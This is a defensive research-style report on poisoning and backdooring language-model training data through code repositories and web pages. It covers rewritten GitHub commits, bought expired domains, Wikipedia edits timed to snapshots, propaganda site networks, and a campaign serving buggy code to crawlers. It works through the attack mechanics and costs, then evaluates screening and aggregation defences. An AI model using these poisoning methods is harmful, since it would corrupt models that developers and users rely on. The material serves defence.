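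About 90 percent of the owners in the July search were individuals, and some of their projects dated back to 2017. The victims also included better-known projects, such as Neutralinojs, a framework for building desktop applications (Faisal, 2026, *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos*).

### What a commit hash covers

PolinRider's malware altered a commit that the repository's owner had already made, keeping its author, message and date. It then force-pushed the altered version, overwriting the branch's history on GitHub. An ordinary attack on a repository instead adds a new commit, which anyone can see at the top of the project's history.

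Git identifies each commit by a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the commit's contents. Changing one character gives a completely different hash. Git calculates a hash for each file, then one for the folder from the names and hashes of its files. The commit's hash covers the folder's hash, the previous commit's hash, the author and committer with their dates, the message and any signature.

Suppose a programmer called Lena finished a small website in May 2023 and signed her last commit. In October 2026, malware on her computer adds its code to a configuration file and rewrites that commit. This example shortens hashes from the usual 40 characters to four.

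| Part of the commit | Lena's original | Malware's version |
|---|---|---|
| Folder hash | 5e0c | b812 |
| Previous commit's hash | 71da | 71da |
| Author and date | Lena, 4 May 2023 | Lena, 4 May 2023 |
| Committer and date | Lena, 4 May 2023 | Lena, 4 May 2023 |
| Message | "Fix button spacing" | "Fix button spacing" |
| Signature | Valid | Missing |
| **Commit hash** | **c3f9** | **08ae** |

The new code changes the file's hash, which changes the folder's hash and therefore the commit's. A visitor to Lena's project still sees a commit from May 2023 with an innocent message. The new hash looks as random as the old one, so the visitor can't tell that it changed without knowing the old one. If Lena had made three more commits after this one, their hashes would change too, because each commit includes the hash of the one before it.

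Git stores separate dates for a commit's author and committer. Amending a commit normally keeps the author date and updates the committer date, so an attacker who wants to hide the change has to reset the committer date. StepSecurity found that ForceMemo, a separate campaign in 2026, rewrote commits in Python projects but kept only the message and the author date, so the committer date showed when the change had really happened. PolinRider's Windows script, by contrast, preserved the original timestamp. An attacker can set both dates to anything, according to the entry on faked commit records in MITRE's public catalogue of attack methods.

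Lena's signature covers everything else in the commit, so it would fail a check if the malware attached it to the altered version. The malware could instead leave the commit unsigned, like most commits on GitHub. It could also make a new, valid signature if Lena's key is stored unlocked on the infected computer.

A missing signature would seldom have exposed PolinRider. If the owners of the 2,330 accounts were typical of the authors Mockus studied, only about 17 of them had ever signed with a personal key. A commit Lena made through GitHub's website would have lost GitHub's signature when it was rewritten, but a developer would notice only if they knew the commit had once been signed.

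### Traces in logs and archives

GitHub's activity log records each forced push with the account, the time, and the hashes before and after. Datadog Security Labs used it to reconstruct an attack on AsyncAPI, a project whose npm packages are widely used. An attacker pushed a malicious commit to a new branch at 5:42 on the morning of 14 July 2026, then force-pushed the branch back to a clean commit at 5:46. The branch looked normal again, but the log still showed both pushes.

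Such a log can also contradict a false date. In January 2026 the developers of Plone, a program for managing websites, noticed an automatic GitHub message about a forced push and then found obfuscated code. According to the warning they sent to Openwall, GitHub's records showed malicious pushes to five of their repositories. One push had added a commit dated 18 December to a main branch, and the developers believed that date was false.

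Copies made before an attack are useful too. If Software Heritage had archived Lena's project in 2024, it would still hold commit c3f9, and a developer could compare the two versions. Other people's copies may also contain the original. Lena's computer may keep a record of where the branch used to point, as Gridinsoft's *Malware Modified Your Git Commits?* explains.

| Signal | After the rewrite | Could it reveal the change? |
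|---|---|---|
| Account age and past contributions | Unchanged | No |
| Stars and forks | Unchanged | No |
| Collaborators and vouches | Unchanged | No |
| Author, message and apparent date | Unchanged | No |
| Signature | Missing, or made again with a stolen key | Only if someone knows the commit had one |
| Commit hash | New | Only if someone kept the old one |
| GitHub's activity log | Shows a forced push at its real time | Yes |
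| Earlier archived copy | Still has the original | Yes, by comparison |

The first half of the table contains all the signals that reputation scores use, so ARMS, the proposed score for contributors' security habits, excludes stolen accounts.

Scorecard's Branch-Protection check is more useful here because it gives points to projects that block forced overwriting. With that block in place, the malware would have had to add a visible new commit or change the project's settings first. But most of the npm repositories that Zahan and Williams studied scored 0 on this check.

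Showing who pushed each commit would only partly help. Holtgrave (2025), in *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*, recommended that GitHub display this information. In October 2026 GitHub began a limited trial of it for business customers, with an optional rule that blocks a push when the committer's details do not match the account, according to Smith (2026), in *GitHub Ties Every Commit to the Account That Pushed It*. The rule would stop a stranger from pushing commits under Lena's name, but it would not stop malware on her computer from doing so, because the push would come from her account and the details would match.

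A developer could look instead for repositories whose latest push came long after the date on their latest commit. In Lena's case the gap is more than three years. Querying GitHub about all 224 million repositories crawled for The Stack v3 would take one user about five years at the usual limit of 5,000 requests an hour, but GH Archive offers push records in bulk. OpenSourceMalware planned to use the archive to find victims who had since deleted their repositories.

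Honest programmers also produce such gaps when they upload old projects, tidy their histories or remove passwords they published by accident. A more specific test would look for a replacement commit with the same author, message and date but different files, made months or years after the original. Programmers who amend a commit to fix a mistake usually do so soon afterwards. No one has reported how many honest repositories either test would flag, so the amount of data that would be lost is unknown.

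Neither test would find infected code that its owner uploaded without knowing it was infected. Trend Micro says the malware also spreads when a victim commits an infected project to GitHub. OpenSourceMalware found 34 copies of the ShoeVista template that applicants had apparently published as their own finished work. In those cases the owner made the commit, the date was correct, and nobody had to rewrite the commit history.

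### What signatures and provenance prove

Programmers have three main ways to attach cryptographic evidence to their work. A commit signature proves only that the holder of a particular key approved the commit, and other evidence has to connect that key to a person.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, makes that connection through an existing login. A programmer or an automated build proves its identity to a provider such as GitHub or Google, and Sigstore issues a certificate that is valid for a few minutes. The signature then goes into a public log. This proves that someone in control of that login signed the file at that time. The programmer has no permanent key for a thief to steal, but a thief who controls the login can also get a certificate.

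SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of rules for recording how software is built. At its lowest build level, a package comes with a provenance record that identifies its source and the system that built it. At higher levels, the build system signs the record and protects it from tampering. A reliable record proves which system built the package and from which commit.

A provenance record could have exposed the altered build script in XZ Utils, because that script was missing from the repository. It would not have helped against PolinRider, where the malicious code was in the repository itself. OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Jumps the Fence to Go, Packagist, npm, PyPI* reports that the campaign later spread to several package registries without any change to the malware. A provenance record for a package built from an infected commit would correctly name that commit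 without showing that it was infected.

None of the three shows that the signer meant well or that the signer's computer was clean. Jia Tan could sign harmful code with a valid key, and malware can use whatever keys and logins it finds on an infected computer. Signatures are most useful for detecting changes that someone without the key makes after signing.

Commit signing is the easiest of the three to measure. Holtgrave's team, like Mockus, found that programmers rarely sign commits, and concluded that signing as currently used offers only limited protection. The team could not check about 10 percent of the commits in its data because the signing key was unknown.

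Evidence on Sigstore and SLSA is patchier. Scorecard's Signed-Releases check had nothing to score in nearly all of Zahan and Williams' npm repositories, but that understates how much Sigstore and SLSA are used, because npm can keep provenance records in the registry instead of on GitHub. A larger problem for training data is that a filter requiring provenance would discard almost all of The Stack v3, because both systems are used mainly for finished packages and most public repositories never produce one.

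### Account takeovers on a larger scale

Attackers can also take over the identity that publishes a package. On 11 May 2026, within six minutes, a group published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm* explains that the attackers used hijacked tokens, short-lived credentials that an automated build uses to prove its identity. They exploited a badly configured task, planted files in the build's cache and read the tokens from memory.

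Sigstore accepts the same kind of token as proof of identity, so a thief who has one may be able to sign a malicious package as the real project. CyberScoop describes a campaign against major registries that used legitimate-looking release signatures as cover. A filter that scored signed releases higher could have favoured the malicious versions.

The AsyncAPI attack two months later was another takeover of an established publisher. Microsoft (2026) describes it as a coordinated compromise of the project's whole npm organisation. Both incidents involved far fewer packages than PolinRider involved repositories, but many more programmers use a typical TanStack package than a stranger's personal website.

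Stolen GitHub accounts are available in even larger numbers. In November 2026 attackers used 4,837 of them to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. The attackers wanted credentials for cloud services. Unless a maintainer merged it, most of this code would not enter a dataset like The Stack v3, which takes only the main branch. But an attacker with that many stolen accounts could also change the repositories those accounts own.

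### Commit timing as evidence

Push times can also show how a person or a program works. In December 2026 researchers published an unusually detailed example involving GitDoor, a program that lets spies control an infected computer. Its operators put command files in public GitHub repositories, and infected computers fetched and ran them. The commands later disappeared from view, but Apiiro recovered 80,409 of them from the commit histories of 104 repositories, according to ThreatRoundup's *GitHub Kept Every Order* (2026). The recovered commands spanned two years and involved victims in 23 countries.

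Antipov reports that the timing of the changes revealed the operators' daily routine, including a lunch break on Beijing time. The timing helped describe the group but did not lead to the discovery of its repositories, which were already known to be malicious. Kaspersky had exposed the operation on 17 November, before Apiiro published its analysis.

Working hours would make a poor data filter. More than a billion people live in the operators' time zone, and many honest programmers there break for lunch at the same time as the operators. An attacker could schedule pushes for any hour, and someone who uploads 250 poisoned files in a single push leaves no daily pattern. Identifying the operators also took years of activity data, whereas a filter has to judge many repositories that have only a few commits.

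Mechanical patterns are more promising. *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware* (Orchid, 2026) describes a copy of one of Orchid's projects that included every commit and listed Orchid as a contributor, but linked to a malicious download on its front page. Every few hours, the account that ran it deleted the latest commit and pushed an identical one. Orchid then wrote a script that found about 10,000 such repositories by searching for the pattern they shared.

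Few honest programmers would replace a commit with an identical one several times a day, so this pattern probably causes few false alarms, though Orchid gives no false-alarm rate. The list of contributors was misleading because it made the copies look like the work of real people. A similar search for accounts that suddenly force-pushed to many old repositories might have found PolinRider. One account in OpenSourceMalware's July search had 25 infected repositories. But an attacker who knew about the search could change only one repository per account, or spread the changes over several months.

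### What would have reached a crawler

A crawler that visited an infected repository before its owner cleaned it would have downloaded the malware. The Stack v3 takes the latest version of the main branch, which is the version that PolinRider changed. Most of the known infections came after the dataset's August 2025 snapshot, so a newer crawl would be more exposed.

Later steps would probably have removed much of the malware. Socket's *PolinRider* says the hackers used long runs of spaces to push code out of sight and hid other code in fake font files. Filters for very long lines would catch many of the padded files, and code datasets normally leave fonts out. The 58-line Python program looks more like ordinary code and could pass those filters. But if its copies were nearly identical, deduplication would keep only a few of them.

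A few copies of one malicious program would probably not create a backdoor in a model. In the 250-document experiment, 100 poisoned documents were not enough even to make a model produce gibberish.

Developers can also search for malware that researchers have already identified. OpenSourceMalware found many of the infected repositories by searching for fixed pieces of text in the malicious code. It checked a random sample of 36 search results, and all were infected. That result is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 8 percent. The hackers then changed those pieces of text, probably in response to the published detection rule, so developers would have to keep updating the search.

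An attacker could have used the same access to poison a model. Planting one varied, natural-looking document in each of 250 repositories would have required about one in nine of the stolen accounts. Planting the 500,000 documents used in Hu and colleagues' main experiment would have meant adding about 66 files to each of the 7,609 repositories. That many files would be easier to notice, but they would not have to run, contact a server or steal anything, so the victims would have fewer reasons to look for them.

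Filters based on account age or past contributions would have kept many of these files. A star threshold would have removed those in obscure personal projects, including all 34 ShoeVista copies, which had no stars. But it would also have discarded most honest projects of the same kind. A developer who learned of the attack later could remove the files only if they had recorded which repository and commit each one came from.

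## Web pages: expired domains, Wikipedia edits and site reputation

Most web pages have no account or commit history behind them, but every site has a domain name, such as example.org, and builds its reputation under that name. Owners rent their domain names, and if an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and publish under it. An attacker can therefore acquire an established identity without stealing an account.

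*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measures how cheaply an attacker could poison training data in this way and describes a second attack that uses Wikipedia.

### Buying expired domains

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive or raise copyright and privacy problems. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images. A developer training on it downloads the images from the original sites, perhaps years after the compilers made the list. Someone who has bought one of the sites' expired domains in the meantime can serve different images from its old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the compilers and the developer see different content.

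They found that 0.71 percent of LAION-400M's images were on expired domains. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of the dataset, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. Older lists were generally more exposed. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.61 percent of FaceScrub, a 2014 collection of celebrity faces. New lists were also vulnerable. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have controlled 0.1 percent of its images for $1,000.

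The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded these lists. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they answered requests only with error messages.

They then simulated an attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target labels, such as "apple", they found 1,000 images that had the label in their captions and were hosted on cheap domains, and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. A model trained on the altered dataset gave the picture the attacker's label in six of the ten cases, although each attack had changed only 0.00025 percent of the dataset. A similar attack made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as explicit in nine cases out of ten.

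Text corpora are less exposed to this version of the attack, because many of them come from Common Crawl, which stores the pages themselves. A domain's new owner cannot change an old snapshot, but the next monthly crawl may collect whatever they have published.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had poisoned a dataset this way, but fraudsters do buy old domains for their reputation. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a network of AI-written sites, many on domains that had hosted legitimate content until their registration lapsed, including one that had belonged to a financial blogger who died.

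### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors often reverse vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a training set. But developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, and an edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy even if an editor soon reverses it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. At the time of their study, English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month.

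The attacker has to know when the snapshot will reach a particular article. The software works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, and Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, publishes its progress. The attacker can therefore estimate

time for this article ≈ start of this snapshot + (time for this article last time − start of last snapshot).

If the last snapshot began at midnight and reached the article at 9:40, and the next begins at 0:30, the attacker should expect it to reach the article at 10:10. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the true time, which was uncertain by up to about half an hour. About 32 percent of the reversals they studied took more than an hour.

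The researchers estimated that 6.5 percent of malicious edits would reach the snapshot, after allowing for edits made too late to be included and edits that editors would reverse before it was taken. They made no edits themselves. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent.

If 6.5 percent of malicious edits succeed, an attacker would need to make about 3,800 to get 250 poisoned articles into one snapshot of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia would probably block the accounts long before that, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. However, they assumed one attempt per article, and an attacker could try again or choose articles that few people watch.

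### Hashes and delays

Cryptographic hashes can prevent split-view poisoning if the compilers publish one for each image and the developer discards any download that does not match its hash. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish hashes, and the most popular download program can check them, though the check is optional. Three large datasets released after the study first appeared had no hashes.

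The main drawback of checking images against their original hashes is lost data. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore discard about 62 percent of the images still available, though most of these had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but attackers can design images to fool it.

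For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed saving articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect about 90 percent of articles from a randomly timed edit. They also proposed holding each snapshot for a day and then applying corrections only from trusted editors, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. In their data, editors reversed about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the snapshots.

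Neither defence works well for the wider web. Pages change all the time, there is no trusted original to compare them with, and nobody reviews the changes. Carlini and colleagues conclude that for a general crawl "any notion of which domains to trust is ad-hoc at best".

### Domain age, edit history and links

The web has rough equivalents of the signals that GitHub records. The table compares them.

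| On GitHub | On the web | Where it exists | How an attacker can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | Domain age | Every registered domain | Buy an expired domain |
| Stars | Rank based on links | Domains in a published link graph | Create or buy links |
| Contributor history | Editor history | Wikipedia and similar sites | Make harmless edits first |
| Branch protection | Page protection | Selected wiki pages | Wait, or use an established account |

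Domain age is misleading if it is measured from when the name first appeared online, since a buyer inherits that date. The date of the last purchase is more useful. But when Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed owners, two of the matches still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse temporarily.

Wikipedia's **editor history** records which account made each change to an article and when. It is the closest match to a contributor's record on GitHub, and an infiltrator can build one in the same way. **Page protection** limits who can edit an article, often to accounts that are at least a few days old and have made a few edits. An attacker could meet that requirement by preparing an account a week earlier.

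**Link-based ranks** treat a link from one site to another as a kind of endorsement. Common Crawl publishes two of them for every domain in its link graph, which covered 119.7 million domains between June and August 2026. In PageRank, each domain divides its own score among the domains it links to. The other, harmonic centrality, depends on distance:

H(v) = Σ 1 / d(u, v),

where d(u, v) is the smallest number of links that lead from domain u to domain v.

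Suppose 30 million domains can each reach a site in four steps, which gives it a harmonic centrality score of 7.5 million. An attacker who creates 10,000 fake sites that link directly to it adds only 10,000 points. But one link from a well-connected domain might bring all 30 million a step closer and raise the score to 10 million. For this reason, Common Crawl considers harmonic centrality harder to manipulate than PageRank, which large groups of fake sites can inflate. *BUbiNG* (2016) supports this, since most of the top hosts by PageRank in its crawls were spam or service sites, while harmonic centrality picked out sites of real interest.

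An attacker can still buy that one valuable link, or buy an expired domain that already has it. Links to a domain usually stay in place after it changes owners, so the new owner should inherit much of its rank. The scores are also public. Common Crawl (2026) reports that marketers use a free tool to track the ranks of about 18 million domains and see how their link building affects those ranks, and an attacker could do the same.

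A high rank does not show that a site is honest. *A Golden Age* (2023) found that conspiracy-theory sites were more central than the average website. Many of the most central hosts, such as Facebook, YouTube and Wikipedia, also publish content from users, so an attacker can benefit from their rank by opening an account.

Penalising sites that sell links would affect many other sites. In *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024), removing suspected link sellers from the web graph cut PageRank by more than 10 percent for 2.8 million domains, because the sellers linked to all kinds of sites.

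### What a link filter would cost

Researchers have tested link ranks for choosing good training data, though not as a defence against poisoning. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of web pages. The model trained on an equal mix of pages from central and peripheral hosts averaged 41.4 percent on 23 tests, against 39.8 percent for one trained on a random sample. Pages from central hosts helped with symbolic reasoning, and those from peripheral hosts with science and common sense. A filter that kept only well-linked sites would therefore probably lose useful knowledge, as the five-star rule did for code. Selecting pages by a measure closely related to PageRank gave no improvement.

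Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the available pages. When it chose hosts by harmonic centrality, it collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as a random order did, depending on the quality classifier. Perfect knowledge of each host would have given 4 to 8 times as many. Sampling three pages from each host and then fetching more from the hosts that scored well worked better than centrality. An attacker could exploit that method by filling a site with good pages and adding a few poisoned ones.

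Links and text together predict a site's reliability better than links alone. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 660,000 domains that other groups had labelled reliable or unreliable. In the December 2024 data, a model using only links was right 69 percent of the time, and one using links, text and changes over time was right 85 percent of the time. Always giving the same answer would have scored 53 percent.

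If such a model wrongly rejected 15 percent of honest domains, it would remove about 18 million of the domains in Common Crawl's graph. It might also miss poisoned sites, since most of the labels came from phishing datasets. A version trained only on misinformation sites scored 47 percent on the full test, which suggests that a model trained on one kind of bad site may not recognise other kinds.

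Asking a language model to rate a site is even less reliable. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives examples in which a model had no information about a new domain and based its rating on the domain's name, which an attacker can choose.

### What recent corpora use

Published pipelines make little use of a site's reputation. Ostendorff finds only two reputation signals in production: blocklists of domains and starting lists of pages that people have shared on social sites. Most other filters use only the text.

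The blocklists remove little data. *FLUX* (2026) removed 0.26 percent of its data by rejecting every domain on the public list UT1. *Olmo 3* (2025) removed 0.9 percent of its pool by rejecting pages with banned words in their addresses, whereas all the rule-based steps together removed 76 percent. These lists mostly target unwanted kinds of content, so an attacker with a respectable-looking domain would pass.

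Developers also discard evidence about authors. According to a comparison in *CORTEX* (2026), the pipelines for four widely used web datasets (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) do not extract page metadata. An author's name in a hidden field would therefore be lost, as commit histories are in The Stack v3.

Link ranks do have an indirect effect, because Common Crawl uses harmonic centrality to decide which sites to visit and how deeply. Paris et al. (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. Buying a higher rank for a site may therefore put more of its pages in the archive, even if the developers who use the archive never look at ranks.

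### The Pravda network

One developer has blocked sites because of who runs them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing domains under EU sanctions from a multilingual model's training data, including the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian sites. The developer believes it was the first to filter training data for state propaganda in this way.

The network covers 49 countries from 150 domains and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites (copy in the AI Incident Database). The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, thought the network was meant to influence chatbots more than human readers.

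The network resembles a Sybil attack because sites that look like separate local outlets carry the same claims. Carlini and colleagues had suggested trusting material only if it appears on many websites. A network of this size could pass that test unless the developer knew the sites were connected. Removing near-duplicates would catch copies in one language but probably not translations.

Researchers disagree about whether the Pravda network changes what chatbots answer. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in a neutral, a leading and a malicious way, which produced 450 answers (infoDOCKET, 2025). About a third of the answers repeated the false claim, and seven chatbots cited Pravda articles as sources.

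*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots with 13 prompts and found a much smaller effect. According to a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025), only 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute these references to data voids, subjects that few reliable sources cover.

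The difference may come partly from the questions asked. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was already spreading, and two-thirds of its prompts were leading or malicious. Alyukov and colleagues' study was small, so it cannot rule out a larger effect on other subjects.

Neither study shows that the articles changed a model through training. A chatbot that cites a particular article probably found it through a web search, in which case it would stop citing the article as soon as the search tool excluded the site. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without the articles. Graf and colleagues made this comparison with planted claims about companies, and found that fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect.

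Blocking the known domains removes almost no legitimate data, so it is worthwhile even if the effect is small. But a blocklist works only after someone has identified the network, and the network's operators can register new domains.

### Owners who poison their own sites

Poison Fountain, a campaign launched in January 2026, asks owners of legitimate sites to help poison AI training data. Futurism, citing The Register, reports that the project provides links that owners can hide in their pages, which lead AI crawlers to a nearly endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers say on their website that they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and The Register's source said that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

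Nobody has published a reliable count of the participating sites or shown that the campaign has harmed a model. One sign of interest is *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin that a programmer wrote for the forum software Discourse, which serves the poisoned text from the forum's own address. The campaign's bugs have no trigger and are meant to make a model worse in general, so it is closer to sabotage than to a backdoor, and ordinary quality filters may remove some of the text.

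Site reputation offers little protection here. A participating forum may be 15 years old, with thousands of honest links and no change of owner, and installing the plugin changes none of this. A developer could block the campaign's own domain if the poisoned pages came from there, but pages on the forum's domain share the forum's reputation. Domain age and link ranks cannot distinguish between pages within a site, so the developer would have to judge those pages separately.

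### Coverage compared with code

Every GitHub repository belongs to an account, even if the account reveals little about its owner. A web domain, however, often has thousands of authors or no identifiable author. Common Crawl's February 2026 archive held 2.1 billion pages from 37.1 million registered domains, or about 57 per domain. Domain age and link ranks could be used for most of these pages, but they would describe the site instead of the writer.

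Records of individual writers exist mainly on sites with user accounts, and Wikipedia's are among the most complete. Yet English Wikipedia made up only 1.5 percent of the Pile, an open text dataset. Requiring a public edit history for every author would therefore discard nearly all of a general web corpus.

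## Screening data by its source: methods and a worked example

Filtering by author reputation therefore works better on code than on web pages. The table compares what each GitHub signal would have shown about an attacker with new accounts, about Jia Tan and about the hackers behind PolinRider.

| Signal | New accounts | Earned trust (Jia Tan) | Stolen accounts (PolinRider) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | None, or a number the attacker bought | The project's genuine stars | The victim's genuine stars, often none |
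| Account age | Days, unless the attacker waits | 37 months when the backdoor went in | The victim's, often years |
| Contribution history | Empty, or made up of the attacker's own commits | About 500 accepted commits | The victim's real record |
| Scorecard | 4.3 on the first day and 9.6 after 90 days, in the earlier example | 0 on Code-Review and Branch-Protection, like most projects | The same as before the theft, and probably low |
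| Signatures | None, or valid with a new key | Valid, because the key was Jia Tan's own | Missing, or valid with the victim's key |
| Platform logs | A recent sign-up, sometimes with a burst of stars | A newcomer merging unreviewed changes within a year | A forced push long after the commit's date |

Only the platform's logs would have shown something unusual in all three cases, and the pattern was different in each. Honest programmers produce the same patterns when they join GitHub, take over a neglected project or tidy up an old one. Ranking by stars, age and contribution history would have placed Jia Tan and many of PolinRider's victims above an honest beginner, so raising a threshold on those signals would exclude more beginners and still admit both attackers.

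A developer can also use the source to group data, limit how much comes from one account, or choose which files to check.

### Testing a model with and without each source

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed judging a source by its effect on the model. The method sorts the training data into groups by origin, such as the sensor or user account that supplied it. For each group, the developer trains one model with the group's data and one without it, then compares their accuracy on data known to be clean. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, the developer drops the whole group.

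Judging data points in groups makes the harm easier to detect than judging them one at a time, and takes fewer training runs. The researchers tested the method on small classifiers with simulated sensors, where each compromised sensor supplied only poisoned data. With ten data points per sensor and a fifth of the sensors compromised, accuracy was 50 percent without a defence, 75 percent with the method and 90 percent with perfect filtering.

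A second version needs no trusted data. It splits each source's data between training and testing, and judges a source by removing its data from both. In one small example, removing the poison only from the training data lowered measured accuracy from 82 to 78 percent, because correct answers counted as errors on the poisoned items left in the test data. Removing it from both raised accuracy to 93 percent. The developer needs a record of where each item came from to know which test items to remove.

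The method assumes that the attacker wants to make the model less accurate. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so the comparison can barely detect it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models did slightly better than the clean one on general benchmarks, so the rule would have kept the poisoned data. On a test of command-line skill, the poisoned models got the first token right 67.2 percent of the time and the clean model 64.6 percent, so the rule would again have kept the data. But the poisoned models produced the exact command 11.5 percent of the time, against 11.9 percent for the clean model, so on that measure the rule would have dropped it. With differences this small, the decision depends mostly on which test the developer picks.

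Honest sources would also be kept or dropped largely by chance, because most accounts have no measurable effect on a large model and random variation would make the model look better without about half of them. A mild case of this occurred in the original experiments, where the method reduced accuracy from 85.8 to 83.4 percent with 50 data points per sensor and a tenth of the sensors compromised. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that wrongly dropping a large group can do serious harm.

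A developer could measure the model's response to a trigger instead of its accuracy, but would need to know the trigger. The method also needs about one training run for each source, which is a problem because the training version of The Stack v3 has 173 million repositories. Small test models would take less compute, but in Hu and colleagues' experiments the smallest model had by far the weakest backdoor, so a test on a small model could miss a backdoor that a large model would learn.

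### Training separate models and taking a vote

Another method limits how much any one source can influence the result, without deciding which sources are bad. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every answer. A fixed calculation on each item (for images, the sum of the pixel values) determines which part it goes into. Adding or removing one item can therefore change only one part, and so only the vote of the model trained on it.

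This gives a mathematical guarantee. Suppose 50 models vote, with 35 choosing one answer and 11 the runner-up. Each model that an attacker corrupts can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which closes the gap by two. The gap is 24, so the answer cannot change if the attacker has corrupted 11 models, and a twelfth could produce a tie. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, and ties go to the winner, the answer is safe against

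(n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down,

added or removed items. Even if all the models agree, the limit is k/2.

More models allow a larger guarantee, but each one learns from less data. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, 50 models together classified about 70 percent of the test images correctly. For at least half of the test images, the answer was correct and guaranteed to stay correct if up to nine training images were added or removed. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56 percent and the guarantee to five images. On handwritten digits, which are easier to learn, 1,200 models reached 96 percent accuracy with a guarantee of 448 images.

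If a developer split the data by item, an attacker's 250 documents could reach all 50 parts. It would be much safer to split by contributor, assigning each repository to a part by its owner's permanent account number so that all the owner's files stay together. The same proof then applies to the number of accounts instead of the number of documents. In the example above, an attacker with 11 accounts could not change the answer, however many files each account published. The guarantee does not depend on reputation, so it holds for new, trusted and stolen accounts alike.

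The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls fewer accounts than half the number of models, so Sybil attacks and mass account thefts are still a problem. Even if the models always agreed, a developer would need at least 4,660 of them to withstand an attacker with all 2,330 PolinRider accounts. Copying also weakens the guarantee, because if honest users copied a poisoned file into their own repositories, it could reach parts that the attacker's account did not.

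*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee covers backdoors too, provided the trigger does not fool a model trained on clean data.

The method requires too much data and computing power to be practical for large language models. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 140 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens into 50 parts leaves 2.8 billion each, enough for a model with only 140 million parameters. Training 50 full-sized models would take 7 trillion tokens and 50 times the computing power of training one, and the developer would have to run all 50 for every answer. Protecting against 250 accounts would take at least 500 models and 70 trillion tokens.

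Voting also works less well for text than for images. The models would have to vote on each token, and the guarantee would have to hold at every step of a long answer. When several words fit equally well, the votes would split and the winning margin would be small.

Splitting the data more cleverly may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs n clean examples, a dataset of N examples can tolerate poisoned ones only in proportion to N/n. If that is right and the model learns as efficiently as possible, Deep Partition Aggregation is already close to the best possible defence of its kind. Developers of the largest models already use nearly all the suitable data they can find, so they have little more to add.

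### Caps, waiting periods and closer checks

A simpler way to limit a source is to cap how many of its documents enter the training set. The cap should apply to the account that pushed each file, because an attacker can open many repositories under one account. The Stack v3 does not record which account pushed each file, so a developer would have to apply the cap to the repository's owner instead or collect the missing data.

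Capping the number of files per account can discard much of the data, because a few accounts may hold most of the files. In an invented example, 900 accounts have 5 files each, 90 have 50 and 10 have 1,000, for a total of 19,000. A cap of 50 files keeps half of them, a cap of 10 keeps 29 percent and a cap of 1 keeps 5 percent. Any similarly uneven collection would also lose a lot. Exempting well-known projects would save much of that data, but it would also exempt infiltrators such as Jia Tan.

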